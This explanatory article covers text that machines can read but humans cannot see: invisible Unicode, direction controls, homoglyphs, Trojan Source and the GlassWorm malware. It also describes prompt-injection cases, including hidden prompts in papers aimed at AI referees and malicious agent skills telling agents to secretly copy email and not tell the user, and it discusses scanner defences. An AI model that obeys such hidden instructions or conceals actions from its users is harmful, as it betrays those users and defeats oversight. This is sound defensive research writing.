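# Delegating oversight to AI reviewers for deceptions humans cannot perceive

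## What can be hidden from a human reader but not from a machine?

Software draws the text on a screen from a stored list of numbers. Two different lists can look identical when displayed, and some numbers produce nothing visible. Whoever writes the file can therefore show a person one thing and give a program another. Criminals have used this to register web addresses that look like a well-known company's, and security researchers have built programs that behave differently from the code a reader sees. When the displayed text looks identical, even an expert who sees only the screen cannot detect the deception, but a program that reads the numbers often can.

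A perception gap is a difference in what two reviewers can sense, separate from any difference in intelligence or knowledge. The program that senses more may be a scanner, which applies fixed rules to text without using a language model, or an AI reviewer, which is a language model assigned to inspect material and report problems.

This problem is part of scalable oversight, the study of how people, usually with AI help, can supervise AI systems whose work they could not judge alone. The hard case is an overseer less capable than the system under review. Invisible text is an unusual example because the helper can be very simple. A ten-line script can detect characters that a senior engineer cannot see. How reassuring this is depends on how much of a reviewer's work is perception rather than judgment.

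### Code points, shapes and tokens

A computer stores every character as a number called a code point, such as 65 for capital A. Almost all modern text uses Unicode, a standard whose 2020 edition defined 143,859 characters in 154 scripts, plus emoji and control characters. As the security researchers Boucher and Anderson describe in *Trojan Source*, software that opens a file converts the stored bytes into code points, looks up the characters, carries out the instructions in any control characters, and draws the rest in the current font.

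Displaying text on a screen loses information. Several character codes can produce the same letter shape, and the control characters that affect how text is displayed are themselves invisible. Search functions, scanners and compilers (the programs that translate source code into machine instructions) read the stored text directly.

Language models receive a third version of the text. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. The model receives these numbers, not the shapes of the characters, unless someone gives it a screenshot. Many tokenizers split a character too rare to have its own token into the bytes that store it, so one odd character can become several tokens.

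### The kinds of concealment

Invisible characters are code points that display as nothing or only change how nearby text appears. If "cat" has a zero width space between its first two letters, the screen still shows "cat", but the file holds four code points and a plain search for the word will miss it. The presence of invisible characters alone doesn't prove deceit, because many have honest uses. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) explains that the code point U+200C, for example, keeps apart two letters that a font would otherwise join.

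Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, found 130 Unicode characters that were invisible in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. They needed such characters for marking documents, so they tested the 235 code points that Unicode classes as "Control" or "Format" and discarded any that drew a shape or disturbed the layout. The count applies only to those three displays, since a character that is invisible in one program may show up as a gap or a symbol in another. It also leaves out other Unicode categories, some of which contain invisible characters too.

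Tokenizers usually register characters that are invisible to human readers. Of the ten tokenizers that Li and colleagues compared, nine registered all 130 such characters and one ignored six. When the researchers placed the characters after the letter A, 64 of the 130 added four tokens each with GPT-4o's tokenizer. A model can receive these tokens without detecting that anything is wrong.

The route a text takes also affects how many of the 130 characters survive. Text copied from pages on Wikipedia, GitHub, Reddit and LinkedIn kept them all. PDF files kept at most 20, and only two with a different font. When the researchers asked public chatbots to repeat a text, DeepSeek returned all 130 and ChatGPT returned 32. If characters are removed before a machine reviewer receives the text, its report of "nothing found" applies only to the text it received, not to the file on disk.

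Direction controls are invisible characters that change the order in which text appears on screen. Unicode includes them because its automatic rules for mixing left-to-right text, such as English, with right-to-left text, such as Arabic and Hebrew, sometimes produce the wrong order. Boucher and Anderson give a minimal example, "RLI a b c PDI". RLI starts a right-to-left stretch and PDI ends it, so the file holds a, b, c and the screen shows c, b, a. A writer can nest these controls to display a line in almost any order. Senders of malware had already used direction controls to disguise the file extensions of email attachments.

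Homoglyphs are characters that look the same but have different code points, such as the Latin "x" and the Cyrillic "х". "Taxi" spelled with the Cyrillic letter looks right to a person, but a computer processes it as a different word. In *ShamFinder*, Suzuki, Chiba and colleagues (2019) drew 52,457 characters as small black-and-white images and classed two characters as homoglyphs if their images differed by four pixels or fewer. This gave 351 look-alikes for the lowercase Latin letters, including 40 for "o". The corresponding part of Unicode's hand-made list had 141.

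The researchers tested the four-pixel threshold on people. Ten paid online workers rated pairs of characters from 1 (very distinct) to 5 (very confusing). Pairs that differed by four pixels averaged 3.57, and pairs that differed by five averaged 2.57, so confusion dropped at about the program's threshold. The raters saw two isolated characters side by side, which is easier than spotting one wrong letter inside a word with nothing to compare it to. However, the researchers discarded all answers from anyone who called pixel-identical pairs distinct, which pushes the scores towards "confusing".

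Encoded payloads are messages or programs stored in a form that people must decode before they can read it. In Base64, a common way of writing data as plain letters and digits, "hello" becomes "aGVsbG8=", which is visible but which few people can read. The document marks of Li and colleagues are both encoded and invisible. Each mark is made of eight groups of four invisible characters, which software spreads between the words of a poem or news article. The article looks unchanged to a reader, but a program with the alphabet can extract the mark. These marks leave unusual code points in the text, while some forms of steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary-looking content, do not.

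### Trojan Source: one file, two programs

Software projects that accept code from strangers depend on someone reading it first. In 2021, Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge showed that a source file could display one program to a human reader while the compiler processed a different one.

The trick depends on comments, which are notes for programmers that compilers ignore. Most languages allow any character inside a comment, including characters that control text direction. These can reorder the displayed text so that the comment seems to end earlier or later than it does.

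*Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*, the web page that accompanied the Trojan Source paper, shows a short program that a human reviewer and a compiler read in different orders. Boucher and Anderson describe the technique by saying "we anagram program A into program B." The reviewer sees a line that sets "isAdmin" to false, then a comment, then a check that lets only administrators past, then an instruction to print "You are an admin." Read in that order, the program prints nothing. In the order the compiler reads, the check is inside the comment, so the compiler skips it and the program prints the message.

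Researchers built working demonstrations of code that does not run the way it appears to, in twelve languages including C, Java, Python and JavaScript. In the Python one, a bank balance that should fall from 100 to 50 stays at 100. A version using homoglyphs, which are characters that look alike, worked in ten of the twelve languages. In it, two functions appear to be named "sayHello", but one is spelled with a Latin H and the other with a Cyrillic Н, and the program runs the one the reader does not expect. Hiding invisible characters in function names mostly failed, because nearly all the compilers already rejected them.

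Boucher and Anderson tested compilers and code viewers but ran no experiment with reviewers. Their evidence that people would miss a change hidden with direction controls is that the displayed code looks fine in some viewers. Vim, on Mac and Linux, printed the controls as code points, and IntelliJ displayed them as symbols. The web pages of GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket, where much review takes place, showed the deceptive version in Chrome and Firefox. Some editors coloured the altered lines oddly, but Boucher and Anderson expected most developers to overlook that, which is plausible but only a guess. The difference between what the compiler read and what a person saw therefore depended on the viewer, and a different viewer could remove it.

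Most of the repairs worked this way. Starting on 25 July 2021, Boucher and Anderson privately informed nineteen software suppliers and gave them 99 days before publication. All nineteen confirmed receipt, and nine committed to a patch. Some suppliers closed the report at once because it did not resemble a familiar type of flaw.

Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, gives a structural reason why vendors responded unevenly to the attack. Either the language or the editor could block it, so each side could leave it to the other. Oracle, which maintains Java, closed the report as "Not a Bug" and said that review tools should deal with it. The teams behind Rust and the C compiler GCC added warnings. GitHub put a banner on affected files, Bitbucket began to print direction controls as code points, and the editor Visual Studio Code also marked suspicious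 homoglyphs. By Boucher's account, GitHub and Bitbucket still had no defence against the homoglyph and invisible-character versions, so a file without a banner could still contain either one.

### People against look-alike addresses

Researchers have directly measured how well people recognize fake web addresses. In *Human Factors in Homograph Attack Recognition*, Tran, Sawaya and colleagues (2019) showed 2,067 internet users in Japan 18 addresses, of which 11 imitated those of well-known brands and seven were genuine. Participants judged whether each address was safe and gave a reason.

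| Address shown | Status | Called unsafe | Called unsafe for a valid reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| amazon.com (identical on screen) | fake | 32% | 0% |
| paypal.com (identical on screen) | fake | 63% | 0% |
| goole.co.jp | fake | 69% | 8% |
| faeceb0ok.com | fake | 89% | 23% |
| amazonaws.com | genuine | 87% | – |
| vi-vn.facebook.com | genuine | 94% | – |

Judging by the "called unsafe" column, people seem to have been suspicious of addresses that looked unfamiliar. Their miss rate, the share of truly deceptive items that a reviewer passes as clean, was only 11% for faeceb0ok.com. But they raised even more false alarms, flagging harmless items as deceptive. Of the same people, 87% rejected Amazon's real cloud-computing address, while only 32% rejected the perfect fake of amazon.com. The researchers chose some of the genuine addresses because they were little known, so false alarms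 were probably more common than in daily life. That choice does not explain the results for the most convincing fakes. None of the 2,067 people gave a valid reason for rejecting the three that matched the original exactly, and only four did for a fourth with a barely different "g".

Security knowledge helped participants only when a fake had a visible flaw. Those who scored higher on a security quiz did better on all seven such fakes, but no one, whatever their score, gave a justified correct answer on the exact copies.

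People also miss flaws they can see. In *URL Inspection Tasks*, Lain, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2025) ran a role-play with 2,673 people in the United States, Germany and Japan. In the American part, participants played an employee with 15 minutes to clear a mailbox of 14 emails, three of them phishing emails meant to lure the reader to a fraudulent site. They did not know the study was about phishing. Without help, they fell for 74% of the phishing emails, and for 79% of those that used a misspelled or look-alike address. The names "googie" and "mircosoft" fooled about nine in ten participants. All of these addresses used ordinary letters, so the errors were visible.

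Some participants had to pass a small task after clicking a link. A page that displayed the address again and asked for confirmation brought the 79% down to 58%. Having to retype the domain name, the part of the address that identifies the site, brought it down to 17%. Retyping works because people tend to type the name they meant to visit, which the software then compares with the real one, character by character. It should also expose a perfect homoglyph for the same reason, although the study included none. The tasks added a delay of several seconds per link and made participants somewhat more suspicious of honest mail. Across all the tasks, they correctly followed 82% of legitimate links, compared with 91% without help, though the researchers did not find this drop statistically significant.

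*Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024) recorded whether participants looked at a phishing site's real address before typing in a password, and found no significant correlation between looking and staying safe.

### Three reasons why human review fails

These results combine failures that need different remedies. One is the perception gap, as with the exact copy of amazon.com. Another occurs when the flaw is visible but the reviewer has too much material and too little time, which is close to the situation in the mailbox experiment. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), a dissertation on malicious compilers, makes the same point about large bodies of code, whose size alone can keep a careful reader from finding a flaw.

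The remaining reason is difficulty, since a reviewer may look at the relevant line and not understand what it does. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) found that reviewers in the Chromium OS project caught most errors in the coordination of parallel tasks but missed most failures to check user input. The study credits the project's developers with adequate expertise in the former and suggests training for the latter. Commenting on Trojan Source for Krebs on Security (2021), the computer scientist Nicholas Weaver contrasted this kind of difficulty with the direction trick. He said people already struggle to tell good source code from evil, whereas the trick has "a very easy signature to scan for."

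Changing one condition at a time is a practical way to tell the three apart. If the reviewer finds the problem once the code points are printed, the obstacle was perception. If showing the reviewer only the suspicious line helps, the obstacle was volume. If the reviewer has the right line, fully visible, with plenty of time, and still passes it, the obstacle is understanding. Boucher and Anderson recall an attempt to plant a back door in an operating system by changing "==" to "=". Experienced developers stopped it because they could see the change and knew what it meant.

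The reasons can also apply one after another in a single file. A scanner can find and decode an encoded payload instantly, but the result may be several thousand lines of unfamiliar code. That closes the perception gap, but somebody still has to work out what the program does.

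## Where has such concealment turned up, and what caught it?

Since 2025, hidden text has turned up in code extensions, academic papers, add-ons for AI agents and mass email. The cases differ in who or what the text was meant to deceive. In malicious code, it was the programmer reading the file. In academic papers, it was the human referee, while an AI referee was supposed to read the text and obey it. In a 2026 phishing campaign, it was the mail filter, and people could read every word correctly.

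### GlassWorm

GlassWorm is a malicious program that copies itself from one victim to the next through extensions for the code editor Visual Studio Code. Programmers download these extensions from Microsoft's marketplace or from an open-source alternative, Open VSX. According to iTnews' *Hidden "Glassworm" malware spreads through infected VS Code extensions*, the worm compromised seven Open VSX extensions on 17 October 2025. It collected login credentials that developers had left on their machines and tried to steal their cryptocurrency.

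The attackers encoded the malicious part of the code as variation selectors, invisible characters that normally choose between two versions of the character before them, such as a plain or a coloured emoji. Briefly's *Self-propagating worm found in marketplaces for Visual Studio Code extensions* quotes Koi Security, the company that analysed the worm, as saying that a developer reviewing the file would see "blank lines or whitespace", and that tools searching for suspicious code would see "nothing at all".

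The claim about tools is too broad, since it does not hold for a scanner that checks code points. JavaScript also cannot run variation selectors directly. As Lil Business Blog explains, a small decoder extracts the hidden program and runs it. The decoder is ordinary code, so a reviewer could in principle have asked why the extension was running something built from an apparently empty string.

Koi's automated risk engine flagged an extension called CodeJoy because it behaved abnormally, not because the engine found the invisible characters. The company's researchers then worked out what the extension was doing. Techzine reports that the Open VSX team first learned of the problem through research by another security company, Wiz, and then from Koi. Open VSX began scanning extensions at publication only after that.

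The first wave was public within five days, since Techzine was already writing about it on 22 October. By then programmers had downloaded the infected extensions at least 10,700 times by iTnews' count and over 35,000 times by Briefly's. The campaign itself lasted much longer:

- In March 2025, seven months before the Open VSX attack, the security company Aikido had already found packages on npm, the main library of JavaScript code, that used the same invisible characters, according to Lil Business Blog.
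- In November 2025, ThaiCERT's *Warning to VSCode Users* (2025) listed three more infected extensions with over 10,000 downloads.
- Between 3 and 9 March 2026, the attackers compromised at least 151 code repositories on GitHub, again by Lil Business Blog's account, which is second-hand.
- In October 2026, Boychenko (2026), in *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders*, reported two malicious colour themes for the editor, linked to GlassWorm, with thousands of installs.

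The method was therefore public before its best-known use. A scanner helps only if the marketplace runs it on every upload, which Open VSX did not do.

### Instructions to AI referees

Before accepting a paper, journals and conferences ask other researchers to judge it. Some of these referees paste the paper into a chatbot and submit what it writes. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that authors were exploiting this by hiding instructions in their papers.

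*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identified 18 such papers on arXiv, a public server for papers that usually have not yet passed peer review. Ten contained instructions for the model to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained an outline for the whole review, with lists of outstanding strengths and trivial weaknesses. The instructions were in white or microscopically small text. They used ordinary characters, so a scanner for unusual code points would not have flagged them.

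The trick works only if a human referee misses the hidden line and then gives the file to a model that follows it. Lin cites an experiment in which injected text raised the average score from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own test, however, the hidden instructions had no effect when the user asked for critical comments. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that some models are still highly vulnerable, while others are considerably more resistant.

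People found these papers with help from a search engine. Search engines index text whatever its colour, so Lin could search arXiv for phrases such as "GIVE A POSITIVE REVIEW". Some of the instructions had been public for months. Two of the 18 papers have arXiv numbers from January 2025, and Lin lists the instruction in their first versions.

Eighteen is surely an undercount, because the search could find only phrases someone had thought to look for. Authors could also hide an instruction in the copy they sent to a conference, where outsiders cannot search, and delete it before posting the paper publicly. The same searches found nothing on four other preprint servers, perhaps because the practice was confined to computer science or because authors elsewhere used different words.

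Some authors said they had set a trap for lazy referees. Lin rejects this explanation because a real trap would use a neutral instruction, such as one to review a different paper, whereas all of these instructions helped the author. Lin also notes that many of the instructions were nearly identical, which suggests authors copied them from each other.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) later used neutral hidden instructions to detect referees' use of language models. It let its 2026 referees choose between a rule that banned the models and one that allowed limited use. For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any model to include both in its review. The chance of drawing a given pair was below one in ten billion, so finding both phrases in a review was strong evidence that a model had read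 the file. A person checked every flagged review in case the referee had noticed the instruction and was only mentioning it.

Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, count 795 such reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 referees who had agreed not to use a model. The conference rejected 497 papers because a referee reviewing on the paper's behalf had broken the rule. The organisers put the probability of even one false accusation at 0.0001. They are much less confident about how many violations they missed. In earlier tests, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time, but a referee could escape detection by rewording the output, and the method was public for almost the whole review period.

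NeurIPS, another large AI conference, did something similar in 2026, and this time referees noticed. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer describes converting PDFs to Word files, which made some of the hidden text visible. Auer assumed the authors had put it there and rejected the first paper, but withdrew the objection after finding hidden text in a second paper and reading a discussion online. The accusation was wrong because nothing in the hidden text identified who had added it.

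### Skills for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can run commands, open files and use online services. A skill is an add-on for an agent, consisting of a folder of plain-language instructions and sometimes scripts. Once a user installs a skill, the agent reads the instructions and carries them out with the user's access rights. An attack using a malicious skill works only if the user installs it without noticing that it is malicious and the agent then follows its instructions.

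The most careful survey so far is by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two public registries and reduced them in stages:

1. Fixed rules searched the scripts for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that reads passwords or downloads and runs another program. Rules worked poorly on free text, so the researchers also had the language model GPT-5.2 read the instructions. This left 4,287 candidates.
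2. They ran each candidate for up to 60 seconds in an isolated environment containing fake passwords and recorded what it did. Of the candidates, 762 did something suspicious.
3. Two researchers independently examined all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious.

The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them. One publisher was responsible for 85, each imitating a different brand.

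Very few of these skills depended on text that people cannot see. Of the 632 flaws the researchers labelled, 16 were hidden instructions, a category that covers both invisible characters and comments, and another 15 were encoded scripts. Anyone who opened the file could read most of the rest. One email skill told the agent, in plain English, to blind-copy certain messages to an outside address and not to mention it to the user. Another copied a legitimate skill of nearly 500 lines and added three lines that uploaded the user's files, which a reviewer could miss even though they were visible.

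The low count of hidden instructions is weaker evidence of their rarity than it looks. The study's published, simplified rule for this category matches comments, not invisible characters. Finding invisible characters may have depended on GPT-5.2, and the study does not measure how often the model missed them.

VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes an AI reviewer examining the same kind of material. In February 2026, VirusTotal, a service that checks files with dozens of antivirus programs, began using Google's Gemini 3 Flash to read skills for OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. The model was asked to summarise what each skill does, regardless of how the skill was described. It soon analysed more than 3,016 skills and judged hundreds to have malicious characteristics, including 314 from a single account.

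One of the 314 skills offered financial data from Yahoo. No antivirus program flagged it, since the folder contained almost no code. Gemini flagged it because the instructions required users to download and run a program from an untrusted source. On a Mac, the instructions led to a Base64-encoded script that fetched a known password-stealing program. VirusTotal says the behaviour is obvious to anyone who reads the instructions. The AI reviewer was useful here because it could understand the instructions, unlike the antivirus programs, and could read thousands of skills, more than a person could.

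OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub, then used the model's verdicts to decide which skills to publish. OpenClaw says ClawHub automatically approves skills the model classifies as benign, adds a warning label to suspicious ones, and blocks malicious ones. ClawHub also rescans every active skill daily. The maintainers warn that a carefully written hidden instruction may get through and that "a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe".

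Three further surveys used different tools. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, combined language models with fixed rules, then confirmed malicious skills by hand, though they did not have time to check everything their tools flagged. *MalSkills* (2026) covered seven registries with a detector that combines a neural network with symbolic rules. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, compared three automated checks on the same skills.

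| Survey | Skills examined | Flagged | Confirmed malicious by people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 4,287 | 157 |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 534 (critical) | 76 |
| *MalSkills* | 150,108 | 620 | 400 |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 35,600 | none published |

The share of skills confirmed as malicious runs from 0.16% to 1.9%, but the surveys used different registries, dates and definitions, so the range is weak evidence of how common malicious skills are. Findings on attack methods also differ. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' detector found prompt injection, meaning deceptive instructions to the agent, in 91% of their confirmed cases. *MalSkillBench* (2026), which collected 703 confirmed malicious skills from 50 ClawHub accounts, calls such attacks scarce. Definitions may explain part of the gap, because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues count any deceptive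 instruction outside a skill's stated purpose, hidden or not.

Concealment in the strict sense does occur. When Beurer-Kellner and colleagues published their findings, two skills that were still online inserted hidden Unicode text into every message the agent sent.

### What a second search finds

The reported cases include only concealment that somebody found, so they cannot give a miss rate, which requires knowing how many deceptive items there were in total. The reports also favour whatever the finder was looking for. Koi's engine detected a worm by its odd behaviour, and Lin found papers by searching for particular phrases. Most reports on malicious code come from companies that sell detection, which have more reason to publish a catch than a miss.

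Searching the same material again with another tool can reveal some of what the first search missed. *MalSkills* found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that already advertised security checks. One registry, ClawHub, was using VirusTotal at the time. These misses were confirmed by hand, but the total number of malicious skills in those registries is still unknown.

Koc and colleagues compared three checks on ClawHub skills, which look for known malware, dangerous code patterns and excessive permissions. More than half of all skills were flagged by at least one check, but 82% of those were flagged by only one. All three checks flagged just 468 skills. Some disagreement is to be expected, since the checks look for different things. ClawHub's final verdict, which came from GPT-5.5 for nearly every skill, was "malicious" for 206 skills, including 50 that none of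 the three checks had flagged. Without published human labels, we cannot tell whether those 50 are correct detections or false alarms.

Liu and colleagues went back to 413 of the 4,130 candidate skills that their method had failed to confirm, and judged that 93% contained triggers that had stayed dormant during the 60-second run. If that share held for all 4,130, there would be about 3,850 such skills, some 25 times the 157 they confirmed. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that most of the 605 skills that behaved suspiciously but were not confirmed were harmless tools. The 157 is a minimum, but the sample does not establish how many more there are.

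The 94,093 skills that matched no pattern received much less attention. The researchers drew 150 of them as harmless examples for a test set, and two people checked each one. The two disagreed on 12 skills, which the researchers replaced with others. Replacing them was reasonable for a clean test set, but it excluded the doubtful cases from the only close review of the unflagged skills.

### Phishing that hid words from the filter

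In February 2026, the senders of a large phishing campaign put invisible characters inside words such as "funding" in emails offering business loans and credit lines. The characters could hide those words from keyword filters, while recipients read them normally.

The characters came from the Unicode tag block, a set of invisible copies of ordinary letters, digits and punctuation. Security researchers had made the block well known in 2025 by using it to hide instructions to AI assistants, a technique called ASCII smuggling. Microsoft (2026) had written a scanner to look for such instructions in email, and it uncovered the campaign by accident. In a sample of the flagged messages, Microsoft's researchers found only broken-up words and no hidden instructions.

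An early version of the scanner raised false alarms over the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain tag characters. After the researchers excluded these, most of the remaining hits came from security products and people testing the technique, so it was easy to spot the jump from roughly 21,000 flagged messages on 8 February to more than 1.3 million the next day. In the first phase, the scanner flagged between 1 and 2.37 million messages each weekday, with the peak on 26 February, and almost none at weekends. Weekday volumes had fallen by about 80% by late March, and the senders largely stopped using the characters after 15 May.

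The trick seems to have gained the senders little against Microsoft's own filters. These flagged over 99% of the messages using defences that did not depend on the tag characters, such as checks on the sender's reputation, the links and the sending address. Microsoft's system can also take a picture of a message and read the words from the image, as a person would. The figures are Microsoft's own, for its own product, and the post does not give the number of messages that reached an inbox. The remaining share, under 1%, could still amount to more than 20,000 messages on the busiest day, though the scanner for tag characters may have stopped some of them.

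Other mail systems may have done worse, particularly those that match keywords without first removing invisible characters. The senders also used ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service whose good reputation made their mail look more trustworthy. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that the hidden characters don't change its moderation decisions. If so, the emails would have passed its checks without them.

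Another security company, Fortra, had documented the same campaign before the senders started using tag characters, and the campaign continued after they stopped. A filter that relied only on those characters would have detected the campaign late and stopped detecting it in May.

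## When is a fixed rule enough, without an AI reviewer?

A fixed rule is enough when the stored characters reveal the deception and honest text seldom contains the same characters in the same place. Most tricks with invisible characters and direction controls meet that condition, and so do many with homoglyphs. A scanner for them takes only a few lines of code, which anyone can read, and it gives the same result every time. An instruction hidden in the file cannot change that result, because the program only looks up character codes in a list. Users have to trust the list, but they don't have to trust a model. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which uses of the listed characters are honest.

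### Listing the code points

A basic scanner works in four steps:

1. It reads the file as stored, not text copied from a screen, and converts the bytes into code points.
2. It looks up each code point's name and properties in Unicode's public data files.
3. It checks each one against a list of suspect classes, such as direction controls, zero-width characters, tag characters and variation selectors.
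4. It prints the line, position and name of every match.

The programmer can use Unicode's "default ignorable" property to identify the suspect characters instead of collecting them by hand. Unicode assigns this property to characters that software normally leaves undrawn, including all four classes in step 3.

Counting invisible characters helps to separate emoji from hidden messages. *Scary Agent Skills*, a February 2026 post on the security blog Embrace The Red, presents a scanner that rates runs of more than ten tag characters as high severity and decodes them into readable letters. The flag of England emoji needs only six, so it stays under the limit. A file with more than 100 scattered invisible characters also gets a high rating. Any such threshold reduces false alarms but causes some misses, since a very short hidden message would get a lower rating.

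### Reducing look-alikes to a skeleton

Homoglyphs need a different rule, because a Cyrillic "а" is an ordinary letter in any Russian text. It becomes suspicious only when it makes one word look like another. The Unicode Consortium's Technical Standard 39, *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), gives a method for finding such pairs. It converts each string into a "skeleton" and treats two different strings as confusable if their skeletons are the same.

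Take the name "paypal" and an imitation whose second letter is Cyrillic:

| Shown on screen | p | a | y | p | a | l |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine name | 112 | 97 | 121 | 112 | 97 | 108 |
| Imitation | 112 | 1072 | 121 | 112 | 97 | 108 |
| Skeleton of both | 112 | 97 | 121 | 112 | 97 | 108 |

The program computes the imitation's skeleton as follows:

1. It splits accented letters into a plain letter and an accent, because Unicode allows two ways of storing a letter such as "é". This word has no accents, so nothing changes.
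2. It deletes default ignorable characters. There are none here, but a zero width space hidden in the name would disappear at this point.
3. It replaces each character with its prototype, the character or characters that the Consortium's table uses to represent that shape. The prototype of the Cyrillic "а" is the Latin "a", so 1072 becomes 97. The other five letters stay as they are.
4. It repeats the first step, in case the replacements introduced accented letters.

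If a string contains right-to-left text, the program first puts the characters in the order in which a screen would show them.

The method can also catch imitations that contain no foreign letters. Boucher and Anderson mention a fraud from July 2000 that used the address "paypaI.com", with a capital I in place of the final l. A scanner for unusual characters would miss this, but the method catches it because the two letters share a prototype. It doesn't flag a visible misspelling such as "mircosoft", which has a different skeleton from the real name.

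A simpler rule would flag any word that mixes scripts. It would catch the false "paypal" but miss "ѕсоре", which looks like the English word "scope" but is written entirely in Cyrillic letters. The skeleton method matches it to "scope" if that word is on its comparison list. The list might contain well-known brands when checking web addresses, or could be every other name in the same program when checking code.

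Without such a list, a program can only check whether a word resembles any possible word in another script. The Consortium warns that this flags many legitimate strings, because so many Latin and Cyrillic letters look alike. For example, "circle" has an exact Cyrillic lookalike. A browser might warn only when the script does not match the domain ending, since the Latin word is normal in circle.com and the Cyrillic one is normal under the Russian ending .рф.

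The method also matches some pairs that few people would confuse. If one character resembles a second and the second resembles a third, all three get the same prototype, even if the first and third look less alike. The Consortium accepts this because measuring degrees of similarity would take more computation and better data. Whether two characters look alike also depends on the font, and programming fonts usually draw I and l differently.

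### Warnings now in use

Since Trojan Source was disclosed in 2021, ordinary programming tools have adopted rules like these. GCC's *Bug 103026* records the C compiler's new check for direction controls in comments, quoted text and names. By default, GCC warns only about unclosed controls, which can rearrange the code after a comment. A closed control affects only the text inside it. Users can make the compiler warn about every direction control or turn the check off.

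The Rust compiler goes further and rejects code that contains raw direction controls. According to the Unicode Consortium, it also warns about names in the same library that look alike, scripts that appear in the library only through look-alike letters, and characters that the Consortium advises against using in names. The developers of LLVM, another compiler system, put their checks in a separate code-checking tool to avoid slowing down compilation.

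Visual Studio Code has highlighted uncommon invisible characters and look-alikes of ordinary English letters by default since late 2021. In folders the user has marked as untrusted, it highlights everything outside the basic English character set, according to Visual Studio Code's *November 2021 (version 1.63)* (2021). According to the same release notes, the default highlighting excludes Markdown documents. That was reasonable for a format used mainly for documentation, but agent skills keep their instructions in Markdown files. Unless a later version changed the default, someone inspecting a skill in this editor has to switch the highlighting on.

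Code-hosting sites warn people who read code in a browser. GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) applied only to direction controls. In May 2025, GitHub added a warning for hidden Unicode text in general, noting that such text can cause code to be interpreted differently from how it appears, "especially by AI". The new warning covers the invisible characters that Boucher had described as a gap a year earlier, but the announcement does not mention homoglyphs. GitLab marks both possible homoglyphs and direction controls.

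GitHub shows a banner with instructions to open the file in an editor that displays the characters and check that they are necessary, which leaves the judgment to the reviewer.

### Why honest text sets off alarms

Several languages need characters that a simple scanner would flag. The Persian word for "update" contains a zero width non-joiner (U+200C), which keeps two letters apart. Without it, the same letters spell the name Behrooz. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" also needs a non-joiner, and the Sinhala spelling of "Sri Lanka" needs the opposite character, a joiner, to shape its first syllable. Many emoji consist of simpler emoji linked by joiners. Programmers also have good reasons to mix scripts. The Unicode Consortium's guidance on source code includes the example of a Russian developer who names something "HTTPЗапрос", meaning "HTTP request".

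Better rules can allow for much of this without a language model. Technical Standard 39 describes the places where a joiner or non-joiner has a visible effect, such as between two Persian letters that would otherwise connect. A scanner that follows it accepts the non-joiner in the Persian word for "update" but flags one inside the English word "Version". The rule is less useful for Tamil, which needs a joiner in only one case. Most of the other Tamil sequences that the rule permits look the same with or without the invisible character.

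Visual Studio Code's first version of highlighting also produced false alarms in non-English text. Since *February 2022 (version 1.65)* (2022), the editor no longer highlights a suspect character if the rest of the word is clearly in another script. The Consortium advises against highlighting individual look-alike letters at all. People who write in Cyrillic or Greek are the most likely to type the wrong look-alike by accident, but they would see so many warnings that they would switch them off.

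Even a very precise rule can produce mostly false alarms when real attacks are rare. Before publishing Trojan Source, Boucher and Anderson checked whether anyone had already used the trick. GitHub ran their rule for unclosed direction controls on more than a billion public code changes from January to mid-October 2021. It flagged 7,444, or about seven per million, and 98.8% of those were harmless. Typical causes were direction controls at the start of file paths and badly formed text in right-to-left languages. The researchers suspected that faulty programming tools had inserted many of the controls. The remaining 1.2% were not clear attacks either. They included an example inside a security tool, deliberately obscured JavaScript, and two cases in which people who had been privately warned about the technique were trying it out in public.

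The Embrace The Red scan of agent skills had a similar result. In February 2026, it covered the skills in OpenClaw's marketplace and OpenAI's public collection. It found some invisible characters, but they came from ordinary emoji and a few test cases for other security scanners. None formed a sequence of instructions or looked clearly malicious. The blog had demonstrated the attack by hiding a working instruction in a copy of an OpenAI skill. The scan is evidence that this technique was rare in those two collections then, but it doesn't address malicious instructions in plain English.

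Suppose a marketplace holds 10,000 files, of which 5 are malicious. A rule catches all 5 and also flags 200 harmless files. Its miss rate is zero and it wrongly flags about 2% of the harmless files, but only 5 of its 205 flags, or about 2.4%, are correct.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to a flagged file. If a person needs two minutes to check each one, all 205 take just under seven hours, compared with about 333 hours for the whole marketplace. If the marketplace deletes flagged files automatically, it removes 40 harmless files for every malicious one. If an exception for emoji and joiners eliminated 180 of the false alarms, 5 of the remaining 25 flags (20%) would be real, and a tired reviewer would be less likely to dismiss a real one.

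### Removing suspect characters or showing them

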